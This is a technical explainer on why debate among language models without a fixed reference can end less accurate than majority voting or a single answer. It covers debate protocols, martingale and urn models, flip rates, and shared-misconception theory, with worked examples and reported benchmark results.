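# Why debate between language models without a fixed reference can end below the accuracy of a single model

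## What model-to-model debate is, and what counts as an anchor

In multi-agent debate, several language models answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own over one or more rounds. A vote on the final answers usually decides the group's result. Most studies use copies of one model, which can answer the same question differently because a model samples each piece of text from a probability distribution. Researchers began using debate in 2023 to get more correct answers from existing models without further training. In later experiments, some groups were less accurate after debating than before. Whether debate helps or hurts seems to depend a good deal on whether anything in the exchange stays fixed while the answers change.

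### The standard protocol

Du, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, set out the protocol that much later work copies. The paper first appeared as a preprint in May 2023.

1. Every model receives the question and answers it alone, writing out its reasoning. This stage is round 0.
2. A program copies the other models' answers and reasoning into each model's prompt.
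3. Each model writes a new answer. All of them do so at once, so no model sees a revision until the next round.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat for a number of rounds that the experimenter has chosen in advance. If the models still disagree at the end, the most common answer wins.

Du and colleagues count the independent answers (round 0 in this report) as round 1, so the "two rounds" in their main experiments are those answers and one revision.

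One sentence in the prompt pushes the models to revise their answers. It follows the list of other agents' answers, begins "Using the opinion of other agents as additional advice", and asks for an updated response. Du and colleagues also tried a version that begins "Based off the opinion of other agents". Neither wording gives the models a way to tell good advice from bad. With the second wording, the models agreed sooner (96.1% agreement after three rounds on grade-school maths problems, against 92.3% with the first) and were right less often.

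In a hypothetical debate, three models are asked which planet has the shortest day: (A) Earth, (B) Jupiter, (C) Saturn or (D) Neptune. The right answer is B. Jupiter turns once in just under ten hours, and Saturn in about ten and a half. At round 0, models 1 and 2 answer B from memory and give no argument. Model 3 answers C, arguing that Saturn must spin fastest because it bulges more at its equator than any other planet. Saturn does bulge the most, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because Saturn is also much less dense than Jupiter. A vote at this point would return B.

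In round 1, model 1 keeps B. Model 2 adopts the argument about the bulge and switches to C, while model 3 sees two Bs given without reasons and keeps C. In round 2, model 1 sees two answers of C, each with a reason, and also switches. The final vote is 3–0 for the wrong planet, a case of wrong unanimity. Models 1 and 2 have each made a harmful flip, a change from a right answer to a wrong one. If model 3 had reworked its inference after reading the two Bs, the same prompt would have produced a helpful flip and a unanimous right answer. The outcome depends on how the models handle the arguments in their prompts, because the exchange contains nothing else.

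### The judge in the older proposal

Debate between AI systems predates this protocol, and it originally included a judge. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. In their game, two agents see a question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements. A human judge then reads the exchange and picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, and the proposal rests on the claim that lying in such a game is harder than refuting a lie.

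The judge does not need to be able to answer the question. Suppose a debater states how many prime numbers there are below some enormous number, and how many below half of it. If the total is false, the count for one of the two halves is also false, and the opponent says which. The debaters keep halving the range until one number is left, and the judge only has to check whether that number is prime, which is easy enough to get right. Irving and colleagues prove that, with perfect play, a judge limited to fast (polynomial-time) computation can decide any problem in PSPACE this way. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory and any amount of time.

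Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier, which they trained beforehand and then left unchanged. One debater argued for the true digit and one for a false digit, and they took turns revealing single pixels. Given six random pixels, the classifier identified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. After a six-pixel debate, the honest side won on 88.9% of images. Part of that rise came from an easier task, because the judge in the debate compared only the two claimed digits. When it chose among all ten, the honest side won 74.4% of the time. The debaters could pick misleading pixels but could not forge any. Irving and colleagues treat this as a condition for debate to work, because two agents cannot usefully argue over a coin flip "if the coin is never revealed".

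Du and colleagues cite this proposal and note that it relies on humans to assess the debate. Their own protocol has no judge and takes the debaters' final answers as the verdict. Evidence that a judge learns from a debate therefore doesn't show that debaters without a judge converge on the truth. The later protocol also asks every model to reconsider its answer in every round, whereas an agent that abandons its answer halfway through the 2018 game loses. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, note that the newer form is sometimes called multi-agent deliberation.

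### Internal and external anchors

In this report, an anchor is a reference that the debate cannot change, such as a source text, a checker's verdict, a judge's own information or a frozen set of first answers. Debate is unanchored when the models' only input after the question is their own changing output. Papers rarely use the word "unanchored" and tend to call this "vanilla" or "unguided" debate.

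An external anchor brings in information from outside the debating models. In the planet example, a printed table of rotation periods would be an external anchor. The table lists a shorter period for Jupiter than for Saturn, and a persuasive argument about the bulge can't change that. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) describes such an arrangement with human debaters, who quote from a text to which the judge has only limited access.

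An internal anchor consists of the models' own earlier answers and adds no new information. A program might store the round-0 tally, two for B and one for C, and print it at the top of every later prompt. Model 1's prompt in round 2 would show that its answer had started out ahead. The tally contains no information about planets, and it would have influenced the group towards C just as strongly if two of the three models had started with C.

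Some parts of a debate are borderline anchors. The question stays fixed in every debate, and an arithmetic question, unlike one about Saturn, contains everything a model needs to rework the answer. A model's previous answer also usually stays in its prompt, but in the version of debate that Wynn and colleagues write out, this is the answer from the latest round, so it changes as the debate goes on.

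A judge is an anchor only to the extent that the judge has information or skill that the debaters' arguments cannot change. Du and colleagues compared their protocol with a rival design in which a third language model moderates between an affirmative and a negative debater. On a hundred questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, the moderated debate scored 46.0%, against 63.9% for one model answering once. This is a single comparison by researchers with a competing method, but the gap is well outside the reported error and gives some reason to doubt that a moderator alone is enough to provide an anchor.

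Giving models a shared text has limits too. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) examined panels of copies of a model that judged groundedness, or whether the available evidence supports a statement. Second rounds added little, and discussion mostly recalibrated judgments the copies had already made. Every copy had the same evidence from the start, so they had little new information to share.

In psychology, "anchoring" is a bias, which Tversky and Kahneman described in 1974, in which exposure to an arbitrary first value pulls later estimates towards it. Language models show similar effects in numerical estimation and negotiation, according to the work that *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) reviews. An anchor in a debate is instead a deliberate part of the procedure, and a group without one can still show the bias. The Friedkin–Johnsen model of opinion dynamics, one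 of the starting points for *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026), comes closer to this meaning. In that model, each person's view moves towards the neighbours' views but is also pulled towards that person's own initial opinion. Because the initial opinion never changes, it works like an internal anchor, though the pull comes from the person and not from a designer.

### Majority vote and self-consistency

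To tell whether the exchange itself did any good, an experimenter needs to know what the group would have answered without it. The obvious yardstick is a majority vote, meaning the most common answer among several, even if fewer than half of the models gave it. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, write the relation down compactly. Let $y_{i,t}$ be the answer of model $i$ at round $t$, and let $V$ return the most common answer in a list. For $N$ models and $T$ rounds of revision,

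$$y_0 = V(y_{1,0}, \dots, y_{N,0}) \quad\text{and}\quad y_T = V(y_{1,T}, \dots, y_{N,T}).$$

The left-hand expression is the vote and the right-hand one is the result of the debate. A vote is thus a debate with $T = 0$, and any difference between the two comes from the revisions. Choi and colleagues prove that in an idealised model the revisions do not change the expected belief in the right answer. A majority differs from a consensus, in which no model objects to the answer. Tillmann (2025) complains in *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* that it is sometimes unclear which of the two a paper means.

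Self-consistency is a majority vote over several independent answers from one model. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, on the hypothesis that correct reasoning tends to lead to the same answer, while mistakes lead to different ones. They sampled 40 written-out solutions per question and counted only the final answers. With Google's PaLM-540B model, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, rose from 56.5% to 74.4%. The method fails when a model keeps making the same mistake, because the vote then returns that mistake. When the debaters are copies of one model with one prompt, their round-0 vote is self-consistency with a small sample. Debate therefore often starts well above the accuracy of a single answer, and it can lose some of that lead and still finish ahead.

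### The first results, and three different claims

Du and colleagues found that debate beat every method they compared it with. They ran three copies of GPT-3.5 for round 0 and one revision, and used six copies for the vote so that both methods used about the same amount of compute. They also tested an ensemble in which each model reviewed its own answer without seeing the others' answers.

| Task | One answer | Vote of six | Self-reviewing ensemble | Debate |
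|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 67.0% | 75.0% | 76.0% | 81.8% |
| GSM8K | 77.0% | 81.0% | 80.0% | 84.0% |
| MMLU | 63.9% | 67.0% | 65.0% | 71.1% |

Each figure comes from a hundred questions, and most have an error of three to five points, so debate's four-point lead over the vote on MMLU is weak evidence by itself. But the differences all favored debate, and on three separate draws of GSM8K questions it beat the vote by four, five and eight points. The gain also depended on the models seeing one another's reasoning. When Du and colleagues passed on only the final answers, debate's accuracy on MMLU fell to 63.0%, below the vote and about the same as a single model. They also noted that debates over uncertain facts converge on an answer that is "not necessarily correct".

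Later writers who report that debate "underperforms" may mean any of three things. The mildest is that debate ends less accurate than a majority vote over the group's round-0 answers. When Wynn and colleagues tested three copies of Llama-3.1-8B on commonsense questions, the vote scored 63.0%, debate scored 58.6%, and a single copy scored 57.0%. Debate lowered the group's accuracy but left it slightly above that of a single copy.

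Debate may also end below the accuracy of a reflection control, in which the same models revise for the same number of rounds without seeing one another's answers. This control separates the effect of other models' answers from the effect of a second attempt, which can be large. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B scored 25.6% on a set of hard arithmetic problems when it answered once, 61.0% when it corrected itself in isolation and 58.8% in debate. Without the control, the improvement over a single answer would appear to come from debate.

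The strongest claim is that debate ends below one answer, meaning it is less accurate than a single model answering once. A vote normally makes a group more accurate than its single members, so a debate that ends below one answer has usually lost all of that gain and more, while using several times the compute. The claim does not strictly entail the other two. In Du and colleagues' MMLU test, for instance, a single model's accuracy fell from 63.9% to 57.7% when it reviewed its own answer, so a debate at 60% would have been below one answer but above reflection. Each result in the following sections is labeled with the claim it bears on: below the vote, below reflection or below one answer.

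When a debate mixes different models, a single-model baseline needs to specify which model it means. When Wynn and colleagues had one copy of GPT-4o-mini debate two copies of Llama-3.1-8B, the group scored 64.4% on the commonsense questions, below GPT-4o-mini alone (74.8%) but above Llama alone (57.0%). Scoring rules can also affect the comparison. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), debate appeared to gain about three points over the round-0 vote, but the scoring software could not read some of the first answers, which counted against the vote. On questions where every answer was readable, the gain for the Qwen model was 1.2 points.

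## Theory: why debate adds no accuracy on average when nothing favours the truth

Any difference between a debate and a vote comes from the revisions, so a theory of debate has to describe how agents revise their answers. Choi and colleagues use a deliberately simple model in which an agent responds only to the number of peers behind each answer. On average, an agent in this model is as accurate after many rounds as it was before the first. Such a debate can end up less accurate than the vote, but it can't lower its members' average accuracy below that of a single answer. A debate that does so must involve something the model leaves out.

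### Answers as added weight

Suppose a question has $K$ possible answers and answer 1 is the right one. At round $t$, agent $i$ has a positive weight $\alpha_{i,t}^{(k)}$ for each answer $k$. To answer, it first draws a list of probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of generating random probabilities that sum to one, with those weights as its settings. It then picks an answer according to the probabilities. The first draw stands for the model's uncertainty and the second for the randomness of generating text. Averaged over the first draw, the chance of each answer is simply its share of the total weight:

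$$P(y_{i,t}=k)=\frac{\alpha_{i,t}^{(k)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\alpha_{i,t}^{(j)}}.$$

Choi and colleagues call the right answer's share, $p_{i,t}$, the agent's belief in the right answer. This share is also the agent's expected accuracy on that question.

The agents then read one another's answers. Each agent adds one unit of weight to an answer for every neighbour who gave it. An agent's neighbours are all the agents whose answers it can see, and it counts as one of its own neighbours. If $c_{i,t}^{(k)}$ neighbours gave answer $k$ in the previous round, the update is

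$$\alpha_{i,t}^{(k)}=\alpha_{i,t-1}^{(k)}+c_{i,t}^{(k)}.$$

An agent with weights of 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one has a belief of 0.6 in the right answer. If four of the five answers it reads are right, its weights become 7 and 3 and its belief rises to 0.7. If only one is right, the weights become 4 and 6 and the belief drops to 0.4.

A statistician would use the same rule to learn about an unknown distribution from independent samples. In a debate between copies of a model, however, the samples come from agents with the same weights as the agent reading them. Five copies of a model that is unsure between Jupiter and Saturn will give a mixture of both answers, and counting those answers can't give any of the copies new information about the planets.

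### Pólya's urn and the level belief

Choi and colleagues point out that their process closely resembles Pólya's urn, a classical scheme in probability theory. An urn contains three red balls and two blue ones. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it, adds another ball of the same colour and repeats. Early luck compounds, because a few blue draws make blue more likely from then on. Yet the expected share of red after the next draw is

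$$\tfrac{3}{5}\cdot\tfrac{4}{6}+\tfrac{2}{5}\cdot\tfrac{3}{6}=0.6,$$

the same as before it. In a debate the answers play the part of the balls. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, adopt the same model, and there too every answer adds one count, however good or bad the reasoning behind it.

The proof of the main result (Theorem 2) is a general version of that sum. Let the agent's weights add up to $S$, and let it read $n$ answers. Its total weight grows to $S+n$ whatever those answers are. The expected number of right ones among them is $n\bar p_{t-1}$, where $\bar p_{t-1}$ is the average belief of the agent's neighbours. Its expected next belief is therefore

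$$\mathbb{E}[p_{i,t}]=\frac{S\,p_{i,t-1}+n\,\bar p_{t-1}}{S+n},$$

a weighted average of its own belief and its neighbours'. When the two are equal, the right-hand side reduces to $p_{i,t-1}$. The belief is then a martingale, a random process whose expected next value equals its present value.

The theorem thus requires each agent's belief to equal the average of its neighbours' beliefs. Copies of one model that all read every answer meet this condition, since they start with the same weights and add the same counts in every round. Agents that start with different beliefs do not meet it, and agents that see different subsets of the answers soon stop meeting it. In those cases each agent moves, on average, towards its neighbours, which improves the weaker agents and worsens the better ones. If every agent reads every answer and all the totals $S$ are equal, these changes cancel and the group's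 average stays level. Choi and colleagues prove a related result for unequal agents, using a group-level quantity that they call "collective intelligence". If the agents that are right have larger totals $S$, their belief in the correct answer falls by less than the other agents' belief in it rises, so the group's average rises. If the mistaken agents have the larger totals, the average falls.

### Why a vote enlarges a small lead

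While the exchange leaves accuracy level, the vote can raise it. Let $\Delta$ be the gap between the probability of the right answer and that of the most likely wrong one. Theorem 1 of Choi and colleagues states that if $N$ agents answer independently, and $N>K/\Delta^2$, the vote is right with probability at least

$$1-e^{-\left(\Delta\sqrt{N/K}-1\right)^2}.$$

The bound approaches 1 as $N$ grows, however small the gap. The right answer can have less than half of the probability, as long as it has more than any rival.

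This is because the right answer's expected lead grows in proportion to $N$, while the typical shift due to chance grows only with $\sqrt N$. For example, suppose four options attract 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of answers, and the right one attracts 40%. Among 100 voters, the right answer leads the 30% option by ten votes on average, and chance typically shifts that lead by about eight. Among 400 voters, the average lead is forty votes and the typical shift is only about seventeen.

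The theorem is a weak guarantee for groups of realistic size. In the four-option example it applies only above 400 voters. Choi and colleagues add a lower bound on the vote's accuracy, $1-\exp(-2N(p_0-\tfrac12)^2)$, which holds for any group size when agents are right with a probability $p_0$ above one half. For five agents at 0.6, the bound is only 9.5%, while the true accuracy is 68.3%.

### Five agents that vote, and five that copy

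That 68.3% is the chance that at least three of five independent agents are right on a two-option question. Now suppose the same five agents copy each other instead of voting. At each step, an agent picked at random copies the answer of another agent picked at random, until all five agree. This is the classical voter model, which *The charm of independent voters* (2025) describes as the first model of opinion dynamics.

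Say $k$ of the five agents are right at some point. The next step turns a wrong agent right with probability $\frac{5-k}{5}\cdot\frac{k}{4}$, and a right agent wrong with probability $\frac{k}{5}\cdot\frac{5-k}{4}$. These probabilities are equal, so the expected number of right agents stays at $k$. Since the process can only stop at zero or five, it stops at five with probability $k/5$.

| Right answers at the start | How often this happens | Result of the vote | Chance that copying ends right |
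|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.8% | Right | 100% |
| 4 | 25.9% | Right | 80% |
| 3 | 34.6% | Right | 60% |
| 2 | 23.0% | Wrong | 40% |
| 1 | 7.7% | Wrong | 20% |
| 0 | 1.0% | Wrong | 0% |

Averaged over all starting positions, copying ends with the right answer 60% of the time, the same rate as one agent working alone. In the other 40% of cases, all the agents agree on a wrong answer. Copying corrects some groups that began with a wrong majority, but it misleads more groups that began with a right one, because right majorities are more common.

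Copying is an extreme simplification, because a single exchange erases whatever an agent thought before. In the model of Choi and colleagues, agents keep their old weights and each new answer counts for less than the last, so the group may not become unanimous. Suppose each of the five agents starts with weights of 3 and 2, and all of them read all five answers. The vote is right 68.3% of the time at round 0 and 66.7% after one revision, and its accuracy eventually levels off at about 65%. The agents' expected individual accuracy stays at 60%. Larger starting weights would reduce the loss, and smaller ones would bring the result closer to that of copying.

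The vote gets worse although the voters don't, because their answers stop being independent. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, express this as a loss of effective voters. If $\rho$ is the correlation between agents' answers, then $N$ agents are worth

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Five agents whose answers have a correlation of 0.5 are worth about 1.7. Five agents that always agree are worth one, and their vote adds nothing to a single answer. In the example with weights of 3 and 2 the correlation only climbs to about 0.12, which leaves the equivalent of 3.4 voters and most of the vote's gain.

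Neutral debate, in which belief is a martingale, can therefore finish below the vote without any tendency towards error. But the theorem rules out an expected fall in the agents' own accuracy. If their accuracy falls from 60% to 50% in a few rounds, over enough questions to exclude luck, the debate is biased towards wrong answers.

Voting can be less accurate than asking one agent. On a question where each agent is right with probability 0.4, a vote of five is right only 31.7% of the time. Copying brings the group back up to 40%. On a test made up largely of such questions, a neutral debate's final vote could be less accurate than a single answer, but the round-0 vote would already be less accurate too. When the round-0 vote is more accurate than a single answer and the debate's average agent ends clearly less accurate than one, neutral mixing doesn't adequately explain the drop.

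### How level are the measured curves?

Choi and colleagues tested the prediction by tracking the mean accuracy of five agents, before any vote, over five rounds. They describe the curves as "essentially flat". For Qwen2.5-7B, that is true of some tasks and not of others:

| Task | Questions | One answer | Round 1 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 100 | 81.4% | 54.0% | 49.4% |
| GSM8K (word problems) | 300 | 87.1% | 77.4% | 72.9% |
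| MMLU professional medicine | 272 | 78.7% | 80.2% | 80.2% |
| MMLU formal logic | 126 | 49.1% | 49.4% | 40.5% |
| HellaSwag (choosing a continuation) | 300 | 78.8% | 79.0% | 78.7% |
| CommonsenseQA | 300 | 81.5% | 82.3% | 83.4% |
| HH-RLHF (choosing the preferred text) | 300 | 47.7% | 46.1% | 45.6% |

The results on medicine and HellaSwag fit the theory well, and the small changes on CommonsenseQA and HH-RLHF are consistent with it. Formal logic is harder to reconcile with the theory, because accuracy fell by nearly nine points between rounds 1 and 5. Even if the agents had been almost evenly split on all 126 questions and had then copied one another until they all agreed, chance would typically have moved the average by only about four points. Any initial agreement among the agents would have made that change smaller.

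The larger problem is a drop in accuracy that apparently happened before the curves begin. Choi and colleagues number the independent answers as round 0, so round 1 is apparently the first revision. If so, the best estimate of round-0 accuracy is the score for one answer, averaged over five separate runs. Qwen would then have lost 27 points on arithmetic and almost ten on GSM8K in a single exchange, and the curves would look fairly level because they start after the drop. Some of the loss may come from scoring. In the same paper, a change in the software that extracts answers moved Qwen's one-answer score on GSM8K from 66.2% to 87.1%, and revised answers may be harder to extract than first ones. But formatting probably doesn't explain the whole 27-point drop.

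Llama3.1-8B's accuracy on CommonsenseQA rose from 67.7% for one answer to 71.7% at round 1 and 73.1% at round 2. On arithmetic, its accuracy fell from 73.2% to 63.4%, then rose to 69.8%.

A more direct check, on formal logic alone, compared the agents' current belief with an estimate of its expected value one round later. Over three rounds and both models, the differences ranged from a fall of 0.5 points to a rise of 2.3, which is much closer to neutrality. However, the starting beliefs were 36.3% for Qwen and 45.1% for Llama, while the models' single-answer scores on the same test were 49.1% and 37.9%. This mismatch is puzzling and makes it hard to know how far to trust the check.

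Even a perfectly flat curve would support the theorem less strongly than it seems to, because the theorem applies to each question separately and the curve averages over many. Suppose debate raised accuracy from 70% to 80% on half of the questions, by reinforcing a correct majority, and lowered it from 30% to 20% on the other half, by reinforcing a wrong one. Average accuracy would stay at 50% even though debate systematically changed accuracy on every question.

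### Reasons as well as counts

The model's least realistic assumption is that agents only count each other's answers. *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure* (2025) contrasts the voter model and its relatives, in which agents follow a fixed rule, with language models, which reason in words about what they read. Du and colleagues came close to the counting case in an experiment where agents saw each other's final answers but not the reasoning. Debate then did about as well as a single answer and worse than the vote. This is roughly what we would expect if agents copied answers, though a hundred questions are too few to establish it.

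Martingales also appear in a separate principle about rational belief, which holds that a rational agent's present belief should not predict the direction of its next change of mind. *Martingale Score* (2025) measures how far language models depart from this principle, including a model that debates its own clone. A rational agent can still benefit from discussion, since an observer who knows the right answer should expect good evidence to move the agent towards it. In the model of Choi and colleagues, by contrast, even that observer expects no movement, because the peers' answers contain no evidence about the question.

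Liu and colleagues put the missing ingredient back. In their version an agent also examines the arguments and adds some weight of its own, in a step they call private critique. Let $m$ be the total weight that this step adds, and let $\delta$ be the amount of it that goes to the right answer, minus the amount that would go there if the agent merely divided it according to its present belief. Under the same condition on neighbours as before, and with each answer still adding one unit,

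$$\mathbb{E}[p_{i,t}]=p_{i,t-1}+\frac{\delta}{S+m+n}.$$

When $\delta$ is zero, debate adds no accuracy on average, as Choi and colleagues found. Suppose the agent with weights of 3 and 2 reads five answers and its critique adds two units of weight. If 70% of those two units goes to the right answer, $\delta$ is 0.2 and the expected belief rises by 1.7 points. The next round adds only about one point for the same $\delta$, because the total weight has grown. Liu and colleagues show that a steady advantage guarantees gains that grow only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. Meanwhile, the agents' answers become more alike, so the vote has fewer effective voters. They suggest that these two effects explain why debates often improve at first, peak early and then decline.

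Zhu and colleagues show that belief also drifts towards the truth if, instead of counting all answers equally, agents give more weight to confident ones and confident answers are more likely to be right. They also propose starting the debate from a more varied set of answers, which makes a right answer more likely to be present, but later rounds still favour neither right nor wrong answers. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026) treats the martingale as one regime among others, alongside the theory in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection* (Hu, Tan and colleagues, 2025), in which debate can beat the vote.

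In *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (2026), debate among identical Qwen3-32B models raised the accuracy of their majority answer from 36.5% to 51.0% on 200 questions. Neutral mixing can raise a vote's accuracy somewhat when wrong answers lead on many questions, as in the example with agents at 0.4, but a rise of 14.5 points would take an unusual mix of questions. More probably, the models could tell better arguments from worse ones on this material, so the debate favoured the truth.

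$\delta$ can equally be negative. If only half of the critique's weight had gone to the right answer in the example above, the expected belief would have dropped by 1.7 points instead of rising. $\delta$ was negative in the debate about the shortest day, where counting alone would have added more weight to Jupiter than to Saturn, but the argument about the bulge outweighed the count.

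## Theory: when debate lowers accuracy, and what a fixed reference changes

When $\delta$ is negative, each round of debate lowers the agents' accuracy. How far accuracy can fall and where it stops falling depend on how often agents switch from right answers to wrong ones and how often they switch from wrong to right.

### The flip rule

Let $p_t$ be the share of agents that are right at round $t$, averaged over a set of questions. In the next round a right agent turns wrong with probability $v$ (a harmful flip), and a wrong agent turns right with probability $r$ (a helpful flip). The right agents after that round are the ones that stayed right plus the ones that switched to the right answer:

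$$p_{t+1}=p_t(1-v)+(1-p_t)\,r.$$

Subtracting $p_t$ from both sides leaves a change of $r(1-p_t)-v\,p_t$. Accuracy therefore falls whenever $v\,p_t$ exceeds $r(1-p_t)$, and it stops moving when the two are equal, at

$$p^*=\frac{r}{r+v}.$$

Each round multiplies the distance from this resting point by $1-r-v$.

Suppose 70 of 100 agents start out right, with $v=0.2$ and $r=0.3$. On average, 14 right agents turn wrong in the first revision and 9 wrong agents turn right, which leaves 65 right. In the second, 13 turn wrong and 10.5 turn right, which leaves 62.5. Accuracy keeps falling towards 0.60. Each wrong agent is more likely to flip than each right one, but accuracy still falls because there are more right agents to lose. At 70% accuracy, a wrong agent has to be about 2.3 times as likely to flip as a right one to keep accuracy steady. At 90%, it has to be nine times as likely. Flip rates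 that improve a weak model can therefore lower the accuracy of a strong one.

In the neutral debate of the martingale result, $v\,p$ and $r(1-p)$ are equal at every level of accuracy.

The rule describes the average agent, so a fall in $p$ is relevant to the claim that debate ends with lower accuracy than a single answer. If the agents finish in unanimous agreement, the group's answer is exactly as accurate as the average agent. To show that other agents' messages caused the fall, an experimenter would have to compare $v$ and $r$ with the corresponding rates in a reflection control.

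Fixed rates are only an illustration, because in a real debate the rates depend on how many peers hold each answer, and the agents that change their minds easily tend to do so early, leaving firmer ones behind. Still, two constant rates can roughly describe some conversations between models. In *Seeing the Forest for the Trees*, Simhi, Nikankin and colleagues (2026) had two copies of a model argue opposite sides of a subjective choice for ten rounds, and estimated how often a pair moved from disagreement to agreement and back. Pooled over many conversations, the two rates predicted the share of agreeing pairs with an average error of 7.06 percentage points, compared with 12.22 for a constant guess. The algebra is the same as the flip rule's, but these questions had no right answer, so the result concerns agreement and not accuracy.

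### What could tip the balance

Conformity alone can't make a debate less accurate than a majority vote on the agents' initial answers. If every agent adopted the majority answer from round 0, the debate would return the same answer as the vote. Such a debate can still be less accurate than a single agent, but only when the vote is too. For example, if five agents are each right with probability 0.9 on half of the questions and 0.3 on the other half, a single answer is right 60% of the time and the majority answer 57.7%.

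A debate can do worse than both only if it overturns majorities that were right at the start. One possibility is that the wrong answer comes with the better-sounding argument, like the equatorial bulge in the example about the shortest day. Another is that a prompt asking for an updated answer may make agents switch whether or not they have learned anything. Suppose agents facing four options switch at a constant rate $v$ and pick among the other three at random. Agents that are right then move to a wrong answer at rate $v$, but only a third of the switches by wrong agents land on the right answer, so the rate of correction is $r=v/3$ and accuracy falls towards 25%, the level of guessing.

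Errors that the agents have in common are a further possibility, and this is the one with the most developed theory.

### Majorities and shared misconceptions

Estornell and Liu (2024), in *Multi-LLM Debate*, describe a model's answer as the product of two steps. The model infers an underlying idea, or "latent concept", from what it reads, and then writes an answer that fits this idea. Let $\theta$ be a concept, $x$ the question, $\phi_i$ the settings of model $i$ (its training and architecture), and $z_1,\dots,z_n$ the answers from the previous round. The probability of a new answer $z_i'$ is then proportional to

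$$\sum_{\theta}P(z_i'\mid\theta,\phi_i)\,P(x\mid\theta,\phi_i)\,P(\theta\mid\phi_i)\prod_{j=1}^{n}P(z_j\mid\theta,\phi_i).$$

Without the final product, this expression describes how the model would answer alone. The product is the "skew" that the other agents cause. It gives the most weight to whichever concept makes their answers most probable, whether those answers are right or wrong.

Each peer answer an agent reads multiplies its odds here, whereas in the urn model of Choi and colleagues it adds to the agent's weights. Suppose an agent on its own favours the right concept by four to one, and each wrong answer it reads is twice as probable under the wrong concept as under the right one. Two such answers make the odds even. Five make them eight to one against the right concept, lowering the agent's belief in it from 80% to 11%. In the urn model, an agent with starting weights of 4 and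 1 would still be at 40% after five wrong answers. If the five answers come from copies of one model repeating one mistake, the agent counts the same evidence five times.

The formula makes the strong assumption that once a model has settled on a concept, the question and the other answers no longer influence what it writes. It therefore can't describe an agent that accepts the group's general idea and then notices, while working through the question, that the idea doesn't fit.

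Estornell and Liu derive three main results from this setup:

- With identical agents, the chance that a round changes the most likely concept goes to zero as the number of agents grows without limit (Theorem 5.1). In a very large group, all the copies infer the same concept and answer from it, and those answers then point back to the same concept.
- If $m$ of the answers share a most likely concept, then as $m$ grows without limit that concept alone determines the next answer (Theorem 5.2). The other answers no longer matter, and neither does the question.
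- The more agents share a misconception, the lower the group's expected accuracy in the final round (Theorem 5.4). A model has a misconception, by their definition, if some wrong concept seems to it to explain more than half of the questions on a topic better than the true concept does.

The first two theorems concern limits, while actual debates usually involve three to ten agents. The last theorem doesn't rely on a limit, but it compares groups with more and fewer mistaken members. A group with more mistaken members would also do worse in a plain vote, so the theorem doesn't establish that debating is worse than not debating. It does suggest why adding agents may not help, since models with similar training data are likely to share misconceptions. In one of Estornell and Liu's examples, several models correctly connect the song "Take Me Home, Country Roads" with West Virginia, but then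 treat West Virginia and Virginia as the same place and all give the same wrong answer, so none can correct the others.

Estornell and Liu also tested directly whether a majority influences a model's answer. They showed models eleven prepared answers, varied how many supported a chosen target, and recorded how often the models gave the target answer. Models gave it more often when more of the prepared answers supported it. The target was false both on the arithmetic questions, where it was the correct result minus 30, and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common false beliefs. So models do follow a majority into error, at least when an experimenter has arranged that majority.

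In ordinary debates, accuracy rarely fell below that of a single answer. Six copies of a model debated for ten rounds, with four models tested on four benchmarks, and the group ended above a single answer in 15 of 16 cases. GPT-3.5 rose from 53% to 88% on arithmetic. The exception was Mistral 7B on MMLU, which fell from 66% to 65%, well within the margin of error. These results are evidence against a general claim that debate ends below a single answer, but they don't show whether it ends below a vote, because the comparison didn't include one. Every prompt for the yes-or-no questions also included a source passage, so those debates had an external reference.

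One remedy, "diversity pruning", passes on only the answers that differ most from one another, which should weaken a mistaken majority. Used alone on MMLU, it lowered Mistral's accuracy from 65% in ordinary debate to 58%, and Llama-2's from 47% to 40%. Pruning has no way to distinguish a mistaken majority from a correct one, so it weakens both. Results were better when answers that seemed irrelevant to the question were removed first and a model then listed and corrected the errors in the rest. With all of these steps, GPT-3.5 reached 79% on MMLU, against 74% in ordinary debate.

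### How a slight bias becomes a consensus

The misconceptions in Estornell and Liu's theory are strong beliefs. Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, asks when a weak preference is enough, and borrows the mathematics that physicists use for magnets. Each agent chooses between two options, scored $+1$ and $-1$, and $m_t$ is the average score at round $t$. Leaving out random noise, the average moves according to

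$$m_{t+1}=\tanh\!\left[\frac{\lambda\bar z\,m_t+h\pm\gamma/2}{T}\right],$$

where $\tanh$ is an S-shaped function that squeezes any number into the range from $-1$ to $1$. The conformity $\lambda$ is the strength of each peer's influence, and $\bar z$ is the number of peers that an agent reads. The term $h$ is the agents' pull towards the correct option, $\gamma$ is the size of a bias they all share, and the sign in front of it depends on which option the bias favours. $T$ is the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is.

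For small values, $\tanh$ hardly changes its input, so each round multiplies a slight lean in the group by about $\lambda\bar z/T$. If this ratio is below 1, the lean stays small. Above 1 it grows until nearly everyone agrees. With $N$ agents that each read a fraction $\rho$ of the others, the condition for a collective bias is roughly

$$\frac{\lambda\rho N}{T}\gtrsim 1.$$

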